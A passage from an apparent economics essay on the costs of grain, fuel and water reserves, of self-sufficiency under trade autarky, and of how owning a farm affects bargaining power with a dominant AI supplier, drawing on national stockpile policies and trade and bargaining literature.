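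Dry grain keeps for years, but its baking quality declines, so the holder has to replace it. Norway copied a Finnish method in which a merchant stores the state's grain in the same silos as its own. The merchant buys and sells as usual, but must always hold at least the state's quantity, at a minimum quality. Japan has used a more expensive method, buying about 200,000 tonnes of rice a year, keeping each purchase for around five years and then selling it cheaply, mostly as animal feed. The Finnish method depends on a working grain trade, so if AI suppliers drove the merchants and mills out of business, a government would have to rotate its stock the way Japan has.

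Someone must also decide when to open the stores. In Norway, the directorate recommended that the government decide, with a high world price as a signal to consider opening them. The companies must then make the grain available to the state, as Fortune (2024) reported when Norway signed its first contracts. Germany's federal government supplies food in a peacetime crisis only after one or more states ask for help, according to the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, the German parliament's research service. Strict rules can delay help until people are short of food, but loosening them risks emptying the stores during an ordinary price rise.

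### National stockpiles

Only 30 countries actively use grain reserves, according to Swissinfo. Switzerland, one of them, requires private firms that import or first sell staple foods, fuels, fertilisers and certain medicines to own stocks. These cover three to four months for most foods and about four and a half for petrol, diesel and heating oil. The government guarantees bank loans for the stocks, and industry funds use a levy to repay the firms' costs. The levy costs consumers roughly 10 to 15 francs a person each year through higher prices.

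Finland finances its emergency stocks through a levy on energy. In 2024 the government raised its long-standing target of six months' grain for human consumption to nine months. Oil-importing countries founded the International Energy Agency after the 1973–74 embargo, and its members must hold oil stocks equal to at least 90 days of net imports. A country that produces half the oil it uses can therefore meet the rule with 45 days of consumption. Norway exports oil and is exempt, but in 2026 it began studying whether to hold 61 or 90 days of diesel and jet fuel, according to Eurofound, an EU research agency. Norwegian fuel companies hold and pay for the existing stocks.

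China keeps the size of its state grain reserve secret. The head of its reserves administration said in September 2026 that grain stocks remained well above the common international safety threshold of 17 to 18 per cent of annual use, or about two months' supply. Global Times' *China moves to strengthen food security across grain supply chain in 2026-2030* (2026) reports that the new five-year plan will add modern warehouses and upgrade old ones. The plan also aims for the capacity to grow 725 million tonnes of grain a year by 2030, slightly more than the 715 million harvested in 2025. China's central government budgeted 131.66 billion yuan for storing grain, cooking oil and other goods in 2025, or about $13 a person.

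Under its rules, India should hold at least 41 million tonnes of wheat and rice in public stores each July. That is 28 kilograms a person, or enough calories for 38 days. The stock turns over quickly because the government gives free grain to about 800 million people. Faure (2026), in *Nutrition security*, describes the system as one of the world's largest food-based social protection programmes. Most of the system's cost therefore goes to feeding people in ordinary years, so it is a poor guide to what a reserve held only as insurance would cost.

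### Europe starts again

Norway stored grain from the 1950s until 2003, when it decided it no longer needed the reserve. It reversed that decision after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, and budgeted 63 million kroner a year for new stocks, according to Food Manufacturing's *Norway Again Stockpiling Grain, Citing Pandemic, War, Climate Change*. The new stocks are due to reach 82,500 tonnes by 2029.

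In spring 2026 three members of Norway's parliament proposed doubling the reserve to six months. The minister replied that the reserve was a temporary buffer and that the money would do more good elsewhere. A majority of the parliamentary committee instead asked for a plan to store critical farm inputs, as Finland does. The state already spends 15.5 million kroner a year on stored seed grain, yet for several years Norway has had to import seed, some of it poorly suited to local conditions. *Norway's Food Test* (Teige, 2026) reports that in November an official commission concluded that the country's food system was not ready for war or a major crisis.

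Sweden set aside 575 million kronor in its 2026 budget to establish grain stores, starting in the north. Germany already keeps wheat, oats, rice, pulses and condensed milk at about 150 secret sites, according to Ziegler (2025). Its agriculture minister, Alois Rainer, wants to add ready-to-eat food such as tinned ravioli. Manufacturers and shops would hold an "untouchable reserve" on their own premises and sell the tins before they expire, UNITED24 Media reported.

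Rainer asked for €30 million to start and €70 to 80 million a year afterwards, according to an account of his interview in the Russian farm newspaper Сельская жизнь (*В Германии нарастят госпродрезервы*). The yearly sum is less than €1 per person in Germany and about 1 per cent of the ministry's €6.99 billion budget for 2027 (Bundestag, *Haushalt 2027*, 2026). Norway's grain reserve also costs less than €1 per person. These sums pay for small reserves, and neither country is trying to store a year's food.

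Energy costs more to store than grain. Germany plans a state gas reserve of 24 terawatt-hours, enough to replace supplies from its largest import terminal for 30 days. BERLINboxx's *Bund plant Gasreserve* (2026) puts the purchase at €1.2 to 1.5 billion and the running costs at up to €180 million a year, which gas users would pay through a levy. At that upper limit, a year's running costs would be 12 to 15 per cent of the purchase price, compared with about 7 per cent for storage and losses for grain in existing silos.

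Governments and politicians give similar reasons for this rebuilding. *For Europe, food security becomes national security* (Tellyn, 2026) lists cyberattacks, extreme weather and the wars in Ukraine and Iran. *Nationale Ernährungssicherung in Zivilschutz- und Katastrophenschutzfällen*, a motion by German Green members of parliament (Wagener, Nick and colleagues), cites the same two wars and asks for a combination of household, state and supply-chain stocks. Experts surveyed for the European Commission's *State of Food Security in the EU* (2026) also worried about fertiliser and energy because of the disruption in the Strait of Hormuz. Rainer nevertheless thinks Germany needs no fertiliser reserve. All these plans prepare for temporary interruptions to trade.

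### Two releases

Japan opened its rice reserve in 2025 after the supermarket price roughly doubled in a year. The government held about 910,000 tonnes. In March and April it auctioned 310,000 tonnes, nearly all to farm cooperatives and other large wholesalers. The rice reached shops slowly, and by mid-May the average price had risen to a record 4,285 yen for 5 kilograms.

A new agriculture minister, Shinjiro Koizumi, then stopped the auctions and offered another 300,000 tonnes directly to retailers at a fixed price, so that they could sell it for about 2,000 yen. The first bags went on sale within days. By early July the average price of all rice was about 3,600 yen, 16 per cent below the peak. Part of that fall came from including the cheap old rice in the average, and customers who wanted the ordinary brands still paid more. In the autumn wholesalers paid farmers much more for the new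 crop, and by November the average price was above 4,300 yen. By then the government had released most of its reserve, which had lowered prices over the summer but could not keep them down once the cheap rice ran short.

The oil release during the Iran war was much larger but covered less of the shortage. In March 2026, with the Strait of Hormuz closed to most traffic, IEA members agreed to release 400 million barrels, their largest release ever. About 20 million barrels a day had passed through the strait before the war, so the release equalled 20 days of flow. But oil leaves storage slowly, and the United States planned to deliver its 172 million barrels over about 120 days. If every member had kept to that pace, the release would have supplied 3.3 million barrels a day, a sixth of the strait's normal flow. Crude rose from around $70 a barrel before the war and was still above $100 later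 in March. The price might have gone higher without the release, but the stocks could not replace the missing oil.

### Whether public stocks add much

Merchants store grain too, and may store less if a government stores more. Jeffrey Williams and Brian Wright set out the theory of this effect in *Storage and Commodity Markets* (1991). Suppose a merchant can buy grain at 30 cents a kilogram and keep it for a year at a cost of 12 per cent. She will store it if she expects to sell it for more than about 34 cents on average. If there is a 90 per cent chance that next year's price will be 27 cents and a 10 per cent chance that it will be $3, the average is 54 cents, so she fills her silo. If the government then promises to sell its own grain at 40 cents in any shortage, the average falls to 28 cents and she stores nothing.

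David Newbery and Joseph Stiglitz argued in *The Theory of Commodity Price Stabilization* (1981) that steadier prices bring smaller benefits than most people suppose. A household that spends a tenth of its income on food loses only about 2 per cent of its purchasing power when food prices rise by 20 per cent. By a standard approximation, a moderately cautious household would pay about 0.04 per cent of its income to avoid such swings, or $16 a year out of $40,000. An equally cautious household that spends 60 per cent of its income on food would pay about 1.4 per cent. On this reasoning, poor people have much more to gain from a reserve, although cash might help them more cheaply.

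IFZ Graz's *KIRAS Project "National Reserve"* (2026) similarly found that Austria needed no extra state reserves for now because of existing stocks in the supply chain and widespread farming. A speaker in Austria's parliament, the Nationalrat (2026), said that about 800,000 tonnes of grain are normally on hand before the harvest and that the study had advised against much larger stores because of their cost. Those 800,000 tonnes come to around 87 kilograms a person, far more than Norway's planned reserve.

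These arguments are weaker when supplies stop altogether. The $16 estimate assumes that people can buy food at some price, and does not measure what they would pay to avoid hunger. Exporting countries have sometimes banned sales in a crisis, as India did with wheat in 2022, so a country may be unable to import more food even if it can pay. Merchants also know that a government is likely to cap prices or seize stocks in an emergency. In the example above, a merchant who expects a cap of 40 cents stores nothing, even if the government has no grain of its own. Wright and Williams made this point about oil in 1982. If a government cannot credibly promise to let merchants profit from a shortage, it has a reason to hold stocks itself.

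### Shocks and lasting price rises

A stored reserve works well against a temporary price rise because its owner can refill it cheaply afterwards. Suppose the price of grain rises from 30 cents to $3 a kilogram for one year. A person with 270 kilograms in store eats it that year, replaces it for $81 when the price falls, and saves $729. If the price stays at $3, her store still covers the first year, but she must then pay $810 a year. She could instead buy ten years' grain in advance for $810 and pay roughly $100 a year to store it. That would delay her paying the higher price for a decade, if the grain stayed edible that long.

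A software fault, a cyberattack or a conflict might cut off food from AI suppliers for weeks, and existing national reserves are designed for interruptions of that length. But if AI systems permanently bid up the price of land and energy, the increase would outlast any stock a government could afford. If the government sold its reserves on the open market at 30 cents while other buyers would pay $3, an AI firm that wanted grain for fuel could buy all of it. Giving each person a ration would prevent this, as long as people could not resell their rations.

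A single seller that overcharges can wait for buyers to use up their reserves. In the town from the earlier examples, food costs the supplier $1 a day per person to produce and deliver. Suppose the supplier has been selling at cost and raises the price to $10. A 90-day stock lets the townspeople refuse to buy for 90 days. The supplier loses no profit in that time, because it was making none, and afterwards it earns $9 a day from each of them. Human sellers often can't wait that long because they have wages and debts to pay. An AI supplier that earned nearly all its income elsewhere would have less reason to hurry, and if it knew the size of the stock, it could work out when the town would run out.

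The townspeople could use the time to start feeding themselves for $4 a day, but winter wheat takes about ten months from sowing to harvest, and a 90-day stock would run out long before then. A 300-day stock would take 222 kilograms a person and cost about $8 a year to hold, and each person would also need roughly 12 kilograms of seed. The town would need people who knew how to farm, and land, water and machinery ready when it began to sow.

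## What self-sufficiency in food, energy and water costs

A town that always grew its own food would not have to wait ten months for a first harvest, but it would pay for its farms every year. The cost depends mostly on how many goods the town makes for itself. Economists call living without trade autarky, and it can cover all goods or only one class, such as food. They have measured the cost of complete autarky in two historical cases, and they use a formula to estimate it elsewhere.

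### What closed borders cost the United States and Japan

In December 1807 President Thomas Jefferson persuaded Congress to ban American ships from sailing to foreign ports, hoping to make Britain stop seizing them. The embargo lasted until March 1809. Irwin (2005), in *The Welfare Cost of Autarky*, estimates that it cost the United States about 5 per cent of a year's gross national product (GNP).

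Irwin estimates the embargo's cost from changes in prices. Merchants could no longer ship cotton, flour, tobacco and rice abroad, so the prices of these goods at home fell by about 27 per cent, while imports became about a third more expensive. In 1807 Americans had earned $90.8 million from exports and shipping and spent $85.1 million on imports. At embargo prices, the same exports and shipping would have earned about $66 million and the same imports would have cost about $113 million, a gap of $47 million. Irwin subtracts $7.7 million for customs revenue that the government still collected, $1.5 million to correct for unbalanced trade and $4.6 million because producers could switch to making the scarce goods and shoppers could switch to cheaper ones. That leaves a loss of $33 million, or 4.9 per cent of GNP.

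The allowance for switching is largely a guess, and varying it gives a cost of 4.2 to 5.5 per cent. Irwin put the cost at 8 per cent in a 2001 draft of *The Welfare Cost of Autarky*.

The loss was modest partly because exports and shipping earned only 13 per cent of GNP, so most Americans' work did not depend on foreign buyers. Some imports also kept arriving because Congress let American ships already abroad return with cargo. In Philadelphia, workshops began making more cloth, glass and soap. Above all, the country already fed itself. Flour became cheaper during the embargo, and nearly half of American imports had been goods such as sugar, coffee, tea and wine. People who bought their food from an AI economy would not have this advantage. Although the loss was modest, the embargo soon became unpopular. The House of Representatives had voted for it by 82 to 45, but 14 months later it voted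 82 to 33 against keeping it.

Japan moved in the other direction, opening its ports in the late 1850s after more than 200 years of near isolation, and within seven years it had almost free trade. In *An Empirical Assessment of the Comparative Advantage Gains from Trade*, Bernhofen and Brown (2005) estimate how much more income Japanese people would have needed in 1851–53, just before the opening, to afford what trade could have brought them. They take the goods that Japan traded between 1868 and 1875, reduce the quantities to allow for economic growth, and value them at pre-opening prices. At those prices the imports were worth more than the exports that paid for them, because Japan sold what it could make cheaply, mainly silk and tea, and bought what had been expensive at home. The difference was about 0.22 ryo of gold per person per year, when average income was somewhere between 2.4 and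 4.1 ryo. They conclude that trade would have added at most 8 or 9 per cent to income.

The 9 per cent estimate is an upper limit because it ignores the extra cost of moving workers and land into silk and tea, but it covers only the gain from exchanging goods. Bernhofen and Brown chose years before Japan imported much Western machinery, and they think the longer-term effects of trade on growth are probably much larger. An earlier estimate by the economist J. Richard Huber put the gain at up to 65 per cent, partly because it included years when foreign technology was arriving. An enclave that cut itself off from the AI economy would miss new technology every year, so 9 per cent is a poor guide to what it would lose over several decades.

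### A formula for the loss

For modern countries, economists often use a formula from Arkolakis, Costinot and Rodríguez-Clare (2012), in *New Trade Models, Same Old Gains?*:

loss = 1 − λ^(1/ε)

The loss is the fraction of real income a country would give up by ending all trade. λ (lambda) is the share of its spending that goes on domestic goods. ε (epsilon), the trade elasticity, measures how readily buyers switch between imports and domestic goods. If ε is 5, a common estimate, a 1 per cent rise in import prices cuts spending on imports by 5 per cent relative to spending on domestic goods.

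In a country where λ is 0.9, a tenth of spending goes on imports, so a 1 per cent rise in import prices lowers real income by 0.1 per cent. People also switch to home goods, whose share of spending rises by 0.5 per cent, from 90 per cent to 90.45 per cent. Each 1 per cent rise in the home share therefore comes with a fall in real income of 1/ε per cent, here 0.2 per cent. Ending trade raises the home share from 90 per cent to 100 per cent, and the losses along the way add up to about 2 per cent of real income. If λ is 0.01, the home share has to rise a hundredfold and the loss is about 60 per cent.

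In *Trade Theory with Numbers*, Costinot and Rodríguez-Clare (2013) apply the formula to 2008 data and find losses of 1.8 per cent for the United States and 8.1 per cent for Hungary. The average across the countries they study is 4.4 per cent. It rises to 15.3 per cent when they treat each industry separately, and to about 27 per cent when they also count the imported parts and materials that firms use. Levchenko and Zhang likewise find that formulas which ignore differences between industries can understate the gains from trade by up to two thirds. Fally and Sayre find much larger gains when they model primary commodities, which are hard to replace and abundant in only some countries.

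In the version with separate industries, the loss is total if a country cannot make some good at all. This follows from the assumption that people always spend a fixed share of their income on each kind of good, however expensive it becomes. That assumption exaggerates the harm for most goods, such as coffee, because people can live without them, but it is more realistic for water.

The loss from closing the border grows as the AI economy becomes more productive, because people spend a larger share of their money on AI goods as those goods get cheaper. A human community that buys a tenth of its goods from AI firms would lose 2 per cent by closing the border. If AI goods halve in price relative to its own, an elasticity of 5 implies that spending on them rises 32-fold relative to spending on home goods. The share spent on home goods, λ, falls from 0.9 to 0.22, and the loss rises to 26 per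 cent. If the price halves again, λ falls below 0.01 and the loss reaches 61 per cent.

Without trade, the community would still produce as much as it did before. If its income without trade is 100, its income with trade is 102 at first, 135 after the first halving and 258 after the second. Ending trade therefore means giving up more income after each halving, but it doesn't make the community poorer than it was.

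The formula assumes, however, that people pay for imports with goods they make themselves. People who lived on dividends from AI companies would lose more if borders closed, because they would have nothing to spend the dividends on.

### Giving up trade in necessities alone

A community could supply its own food, energy and water and still buy its medicines, computers and clothes from AI firms. Suppose it spends 10 per cent of its income on food, energy and water, and AI firms supply 99 per cent of them. With a trade elasticity of 5, refusing those imports would make them about 2.5 times as expensive. If people consumed as much as before, they would spend 25 per cent of their income on them, and so lose 15 per cent of their income. If the community instead imported 99 per cent of all its goods and then gave up trade altogether, it would lose 60 per cent.

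The version of the formula with separate industries puts the loss at only 9 per cent, but it assumes that people keep spending a tenth of their income on necessities and therefore consume 60 per cent less of them, which nobody could do with food for long. The result also depends heavily on the elasticity. If it were 2 instead of 5, necessities would cost ten times as much, and buying the same amount would take the community's whole income. Trade statistics are therefore a weak basis for pricing a reserve, and it is safer to look at what farms, power systems and wells need.

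Richer people can afford self-supply more easily. In the town from the earlier examples, a day's food for one person costs $1 from the supplier and $4 if the town grows its own. Growing all of it costs an extra $1,095 per person a year, which is 2.7 per cent of an income of $40,000 but 0.3 per cent of an income of $400,000. The town could also grow a quarter of its food and buy the rest. That would cost each person an extra $274 a year and keep some fields, machines and farmers at work, though the town would need to expand its farming quickly if the supplier stopped selling.

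### Food

Hardly any country produces enough of every food group in a healthy diet. Stehl, Vonderschmidt and colleagues (2025), in *Gap between national food production and food-based dietary guidance*, compared the output of 186 countries in 2020 with a diet recommended by the conservation group WWF. The diet has seven food groups: starchy staples, vegetables, fruit, dairy, meat, fish, and a group for legumes, nuts and seeds. Only Guyana produced enough of all seven, while China and Vietnam produced enough of six. More than a third of countries produced enough of two groups or fewer, and six countries, including Afghanistan, Iraq and the United Arab Emirates, produced enough of none. About 45 per cent of countries grew enough starchy staples, but only 24 per cent grew enough vegetables.

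This test is stricter than survival requires, because people can get through a crisis without fish or fruit if they have enough grain, potatoes and beans. Stehl and colleagues also subtract the crops that farmers feed to animals, some of which people could eat in an emergency. The results also depend on the choice of diet. Under the EAT-Lancet diet, which recommends more legumes and nuts, no country produced enough of more than five food groups.

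A country that grows little of a crop may be able to grow more, since, as Stehl and colleagues point out, farmers may not grow it because imports are cheaper. They think current output is a good guide to how a country would cope with a sudden loss of trade, but that investment and a change of crops could raise output considerably over the years. A country that expected to need its own food in 2040 would therefore have time to prepare if it began before the AI economy had put its farmers out of business.

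Self-sufficiency is easier for larger territories because they contain more kinds of land and climate. When Stehl and colleagues pooled production across world regions, countries could meet their needs in 1.4 more food groups on average. Pooling within existing trade blocs added only about 0.3, and none of the blocs they examined grew enough vegetables.

Distance is a serious obstacle to self-sufficiency for a small enclave. With present harvests and diets, only 11 to 28 per cent of the world's people, depending on the crop, could get all the rice, maize or other staple they eat from within 100 kilometres. For 26 to 64 per cent, it would have to come from more than 1,000 kilometres away. Wheat and similar grains would have to travel up to 5,000 kilometres to reach most of sub-Saharan Africa. Higher yields and less waste would shorten these distances, especially in Africa and Asia. A change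 of diet would also shorten them, since a village that cannot grow wheat may be able to grow cassava.

Self-sufficiency is hardest for cities. At 0.07 hectares a person, a city of a million people needs 700 square kilometres of land for grain alone. Singapore would need around 4,200 square kilometres, almost six times its area. Its government planned to produce 30 per cent of the country's nutritional needs by 2030, but dropped the target in 2025.

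### Energy

Many houses could in principle run on the sunlight on their roofs. In *Future Residential Energy System Design* (2024), Kleinebrahm and his co-authors studied 41 million single-family homes in Europe. They worked out the cheapest self-sufficient system for 4,000 representative houses and used a statistical model to extend the results to the rest. They found that 53 per cent of the homes could already supply all their own electricity and heat. Better technology would raise the share to 75 per cent by 2050, according to *Energy Transition* (2023), a summary from Kleinebrahm's institution, the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT).

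Far fewer owners would find leaving the grid worth the money. By 2050, about two million homes, or 5 per cent, could do so if their owners accepted paying up to 50 per cent more than they would for an electrically heated house with a grid connection. Clean Energy Wire reported that Kleinebrahm does not expect going off-grid to be the cheapest choice even then.

Winter accounts for much of the expense. In central Europe, the cheapest independent system combines solar panels with a battery for short-term storage and hydrogen for the winter, according to KIT. A house with this system uses spare summer electricity to make hydrogen, stores it in tanks and turns it back into power months later. Spain has some of the best prospects for self-sufficient homes because its weather varies less over the year, and Germany does because its grid electricity is so expensive.

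Equipment has become cheaper since the study. In 2025 battery packs for stationary storage sold for around $70 per kilowatt-hour and solar panels for around 10 cents per watt at the factory, although households pay several times as much once they add inverters, wiring and labour. Cheap batteries help far more with storing electricity overnight than with storing it from summer to winter. A battery that costs $100 per kilowatt-hour of capacity and lasts 15 years adds about 2 cents to the cost of each kilowatt-hour it stores if it fills and empties 300 times a year. If it fills only once a year, to carry summer electricity into the winter, it adds $6.67. At that price, a house that needed 2,000 kilowatt-hours from storage every winter would have to spend $200,000 on batteries.

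Extra panels are a cheaper option for people with land. In Germany, one kilowatt of panels yields perhaps 25 kilowatt-hours in December, so a house that uses 750 kilowatt-hours that month would need 30 kilowatts. That is about 150 square metres of panels, which would fit in a small field but on few roofs. At $1 per watt installed, the panels would cost $30,000, and a battery big enough for five dark days would add $12,000. Households with a field may be able to leave the grid for less than Kleinebrahm's figures imply, since he counts only sunlight on the roof. Most of the panels' summer output would go to waste unless the owner could sell it.

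A household needs much less electricity for bare necessities. Three kilowatt-hours a day can run a water pump, a fridge, some lights and a little cooking. About 4 kilowatts of panels would supply that even in a German December. The panels would cost roughly $4,000, plus $1,500 for a 15-kilowatt-hour battery. A household could stay on the grid for comfort and keep this smaller system as a backup, but it would need firewood or another fuel for heating.

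### Water

Pumping household water from a well takes very little energy. Raising a cubic metre (1,000 litres) by 50 metres uses perhaps 0.3 kilowatt-hours, including pump losses. A person who uses 50 litres a day needs 18 cubic metres a year, which takes about 5 kilowatt-hours to pump. Most of the expense is in drilling the well, which neighbours can share.

Rain is an alternative in wetter places. One millimetre of rain on one square metre of roof is one litre. If 800 millimetres fall on a 100-square-metre roof in a year and the gutters catch four fifths, the household collects 64,000 litres. Four people using 50 litres a day each need 73,000 litres a year, so they would have to use slightly less. They would also need a filter and a large tank, since they would use 18,000 litres in a three-month dry spell. For drinking alone they need fewer than 8,000 litres a year.

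On a dry coast, people can remove the salt from seawater, usually by forcing the water through a fine membrane. Large plants use 3 to 4 kilowatt-hours per cubic metre of fresh water and can often produce it for less than a dollar per cubic metre. At 3.5 kilowatt-hours and 70 cents per cubic metre, one person's household supply takes 64 kilowatt-hours and costs $13 a year. A country as dry as Kuwait can therefore afford to supply its homes this way. The plants are the weak point because a household cannot easily replace one that breaks down.

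Growing 2,500 kilocalories of plant food a day takes at least 1,250 litres of water, or 456 cubic metres a year. If all of it were desalinated seawater, it would cost about $320 a year, four times the $81 that the grain is worth at the usual price. Desalination would use about 1,600 kilowatt-hours a year, 1.5 times the energy in the food. In a sunny desert, about 5 square metres of solar panels could supply that. A desert enclave could therefore grow grain if it had to, but buying grain and keeping a large store would be much cheaper.

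### Resources used and income forgone

All these estimates count what self-supply uses up, such as seed, labour, equipment and electricity. A landowner who grows her own food also gives up the rent that somebody else would pay for the land. In an economy with productive AI, this opportunity cost could become far larger than everything she spends.

The income an owner forgoes by keeping her land can rise without limit as the AI economy grows, while the resources she uses to farm it need not increase. If an AI firm offers $1,620 a year to rent the grain plot from the earlier examples, the owner who refuses gives up that amount. If the offer rises to $16,200, she gives up ten times as much, but the plot still needs the same seed, water and hours of work. Those inputs may even become cheaper if AI makes better farm machinery.

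The $16,200 measures what she could buy if she accepted the offer. That may be a great deal, so she has a strong reason to accept, but she does not need the money in order to eat. She has to pay any of it only if she owes someone an amount that depends on the land's value. A tenant pays it as rent, an owner may pay part of it as tax, and a community that has no land yet pays it in the purchase price. Rising land prices therefore make a reserve more expensive to start, even if they do not make it more expensive to run, which favours buying early.

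The more land people own, the smaller the share of their potential income they give up to grow their own food. A person with 0.19 hectares of cropland, the world average, could keep 0.07 for grain and lease out the other 0.12. She would give up 37 per cent of the rent her land could earn, and the rent she still received would rise with land prices. Someone who owned only 0.07 hectares would have to give up all the rent.

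High rents also give people a reason to use less land. If the plot could rent for $16,200 a year, a greenhouse that doubled the yield would free half of it to rent out for $8,100. The owner would gain if the greenhouse cost less than that per year to pay off and run. She would be using more resources than before, but by choice, because it raised her income and she could always go back to growing wheat in the open at the old cost.

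People who keep energy or water for their own use also forgo the income from selling it. World energy use now averages 2.3 kilowatts per person, or about 20,000 kilowatt-hours a year. If electricity sells for 10 cents a kilowatt-hour, a person who keeps that much forgoes $2,000 a year. If AI firms bid the price up to $1, that person forgoes $20,000, although their solar panels need no more sunlight or maintenance than before. Similarly, a village that keeps its well water forgoes more income when a nearby data centre offers to buy it, although the well needs no more upkeep.

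## How much bargaining power own production gives

A village that keeps its own well and fields gives up rent every year, but it may recover some of this through lower prices from its suppliers. How far prices fall depends on how buyer and seller settle them. The examples of the town with one supplier assumed that the supplier names a price and the town accepts or refuses it. Bargaining theory, the part of economics about how parties share the gains from a deal, has other rules, and the value of a farm that its owner hardly ever uses differs greatly depending on which rule applies.

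### One purchase under three rules

Suppose a year's food is worth 100 to a buyer, in any currency. An AI supplier can produce and deliver it for 2, while she would spend 30 growing it herself. If they trade at a price p, she gains 100 − p and the supplier gains p − 2, so together they gain 98 whatever the price.

With a take-it-or-leave-it offer, the supplier names one price and won't negotiate. A buyer with no farm gets nothing if she refuses, so she accepts any price up to 100, the food's value to her, and the supplier charges 100. A buyer with a farm can refuse and grow the food for 30, which leaves her 70 ahead. She therefore rejects any price above 30, and the supplier charges 30.

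Often both sides can make offers. The mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950 that they will settle on the price that maximizes the product of their gains. He measured each side's gain from its threat point, which is what it gets if they never agree. With no farm, the product is (100 − p) × (p − 2). Two numbers with a fixed sum have the largest product when they are equal, so each side gains 49 and the price is 51. If the buyer's threat point is growing her own food, she has 70 without a deal and gains only 30 − p with one. The product becomes (30 − p) × (p − 2). The gains now add up to 28, so each side gains 14 and the price is 16.

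Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989), in *An Outside Option Experiment*, object to treating an outside option as the threat point. They start from talks in which both sides lose from delay. Suppose the two sides take turns making offers, and each rejected offer wastes 1 per cent of the gains. If the side making an offer can keep x, the other side will accept 0.99x, because it would get no more by refusing and making the next offer itself. The two shares add up to 98, so x is 98 divided by 1.99, or about 49.2. As delays get shorter, both shares approach 49 and the price approaches 51, which is the price Nash's rule gives when there is no farm.

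Now suppose the buyer can walk away and farm. If farming were worth less than 49 to her, she would never do it, and the supplier could ignore the threat. Farming is worth 70 to her, so the supplier has to match that or lose her. The supplier has no reason to offer more, so the price falls to 30, not 16. Economists call this the outside option principle.

| Price of the food | No farm | Farm that grows it for 30 | Farm that grows it for 60 |
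|---|---|---|---|
| Take-it-or-leave-it offer | 100 | 30 | 60 |
| Nash's rule, self-supply as threat point | 51 | 16 | 31 |
| Outside option principle | 51 | 30 | 51 |

Under the outside option principle, the farm that costs 60 gives its owner no bargaining power, because she would keep only 40 by leaving and gets 49 by staying. *A Non-Technical Introduction to Bargaining Theory* (Muthoo, 2000) gives the example of an employee who earns £65,001 a year and threatens to leave for a job that pays £65,000. Her employer can safely refuse her a rise.

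Which rule fits depends partly on whether the buyer can use her farm while the dispute lasts. Muthoo calls what a party has during the talks its inside option. For example, a woman who enjoys living in her house is in no hurry to sell, so she gets a better price. Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, found that when people settle to avoid further delay, alternating offers lead to Nash's result if the threat point is what they get during the delay. A household with a generator that starts in a minute can run it while arguing about the price of electricity, and switch it off when a good offer comes. That supports the lower price of 16. A wheat field is closer to an outside option, since a farmer who has just brought in a harvest hardly needs the supplier until the next year.

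An AI supplier might also outwait a hungry buyer by a wide margin. Muthoo explains that the more patient side gets the larger share, which is why unions build up strike funds and why Margaret Thatcher had Britain's Coal Board stockpile a year's coal before it faced the miners. Suppose the supplier, being more patient, gets nine tenths of the gains instead of half. The price is then about 90 if the buyer has no farm. If she has a farm that grows the food for 30, the price is about 27 under Nash's rule and 30 under the outside option principle. The three rules therefore give nearly the same price when the buyer is weak, and under all three the farm saves her a great deal.

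Experiments give the principle mixed support. Binmore, Shaked and Sutton found that it predicted people's bargains well compared with Nash's rule. In *A General Experiment on Bargaining in Demand Games with Outside Options*, Kahn and Murnighan (1993) varied the cost of delay, the outside options, the risk that talks would end and who moved first. Their results largely contradicted the theory. Players with no outside option demanded more than it predicted, and their opponents seemed to expect this. Still, behaviour tended to differ more between two situations when the theory predicted a bigger difference. Holding out for more may work better for laboratory volunteers than it would for people who have run out of food.

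### The standing cost as an insurance premium

Under all three rules, the buyer buys from the supplier. Her farm costs fifteen times as much to run as the supplier's operation, so using it would waste 28 a year, yet owning it saves her 70, 35 or 21, depending on the rule. Suppose she pays 10 a year to keep land, tools and skills ready, on top of the 30 she would spend if she grew a crop. Against a monopolist, owning the farm saves her more than this standing cost under any of the rules.

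In a year with several competing suppliers she gets nothing for the 10 she pays, as with fire insurance in a year without a fire. Suppose the chance of facing a single seller in any year is 1 in 5. The farm then saves her an average of 14 a year if the seller makes take-it-or-leave-it offers, 7 under Nash's rule and about 4 under the outside option principle. Only the first figure covers the premium. But suppose there is also a 1 in 10 chance that nobody will sell her food at all. The farm is worth 70 to her in such a year, which adds 7 to each average and makes it worth keeping under all three rules. She might reasonably pay more than these averages suggest, because they are based on the most she can pay for food, 100, rather than the value she puts on staying alive.

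The standing cost is a loss for the economy as a whole, because the spending produces no food and only moves money from the supplier to the buyer. A law capping the price at 30 would have the same effect at lower cost, provided the government could enforce it and the supplier kept selling.

### Where the threat fails

A farm that grows less than its owner needs to survive may give her no bargaining power at all. Suppose she has 100 to spend, and her land can supply 60 per cent of the food she needs to stay alive at a cost of 18. A supplier that makes take-it-or-leave-it offers can charge her the remaining 82 for the other 40 per cent, so she spends as much as she would without a farm. Her crop would still make any stored food last two and a half times as long. An owner should therefore measure her capacity against a survival diet of grain and beans, not against her usual shopping, because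 land that grows half of what she normally eats is little use in a dispute if it grows only salad.

A slow start also weakens the threat, even if she has enough stored to last until harvest. The supplier could charge 100 until she sows, then cut the price just before the harvest. She would have paid for a crop she no longer needed, and after a few such years she might stop sowing. She could protect herself by signing a multi-year contract at a price near 30 while the farm is ready to use, or by always keeping part of the land under crops.

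Competition between suppliers can make a farm unnecessary by pushing the price close to 2, far below what her farm could achieve. But a second supplier is a less dependable alternative than a field, because she has to bargain with that supplier too. Abreu and Manea (2025), in *Bargaining Foundations for the Outside Option Principle*, study the reverse case, in which one seller can deal with either of two buyers. If the buyers value the good at 100 and 80, the principle predicts a price of 80. Abreu and Manea show that patient players may settle anywhere from 50 to 100 if their behaviour can depend on earlier rounds. The low prices arise when everyone expects the seller to return to whichever buyer she has just failed to agree with, so the other buyer hardly pushes the price up. Similarly, a household with two AI suppliers could pay well over 2 if each expected it to keep returning to its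 usual one.

Owning a farm also may not bring the price down if the supplier charges everyone the same. Suppose a tenth of its customers own farms. At a price of 100, it loses them but earns 98 from each of the others, an average of 88 per customer. At a price of 30, it keeps everyone and earns 28 from each. It would cut the price only if more than about 71 per cent of its customers had farms. If it could charge each customer a different price, the farm owners would pay 30 and everybody else 100. A few private farms don't protect the neighbours in either case, but a public farm that sold food to anyone for 30 would.

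### Gas, medicines and electricity

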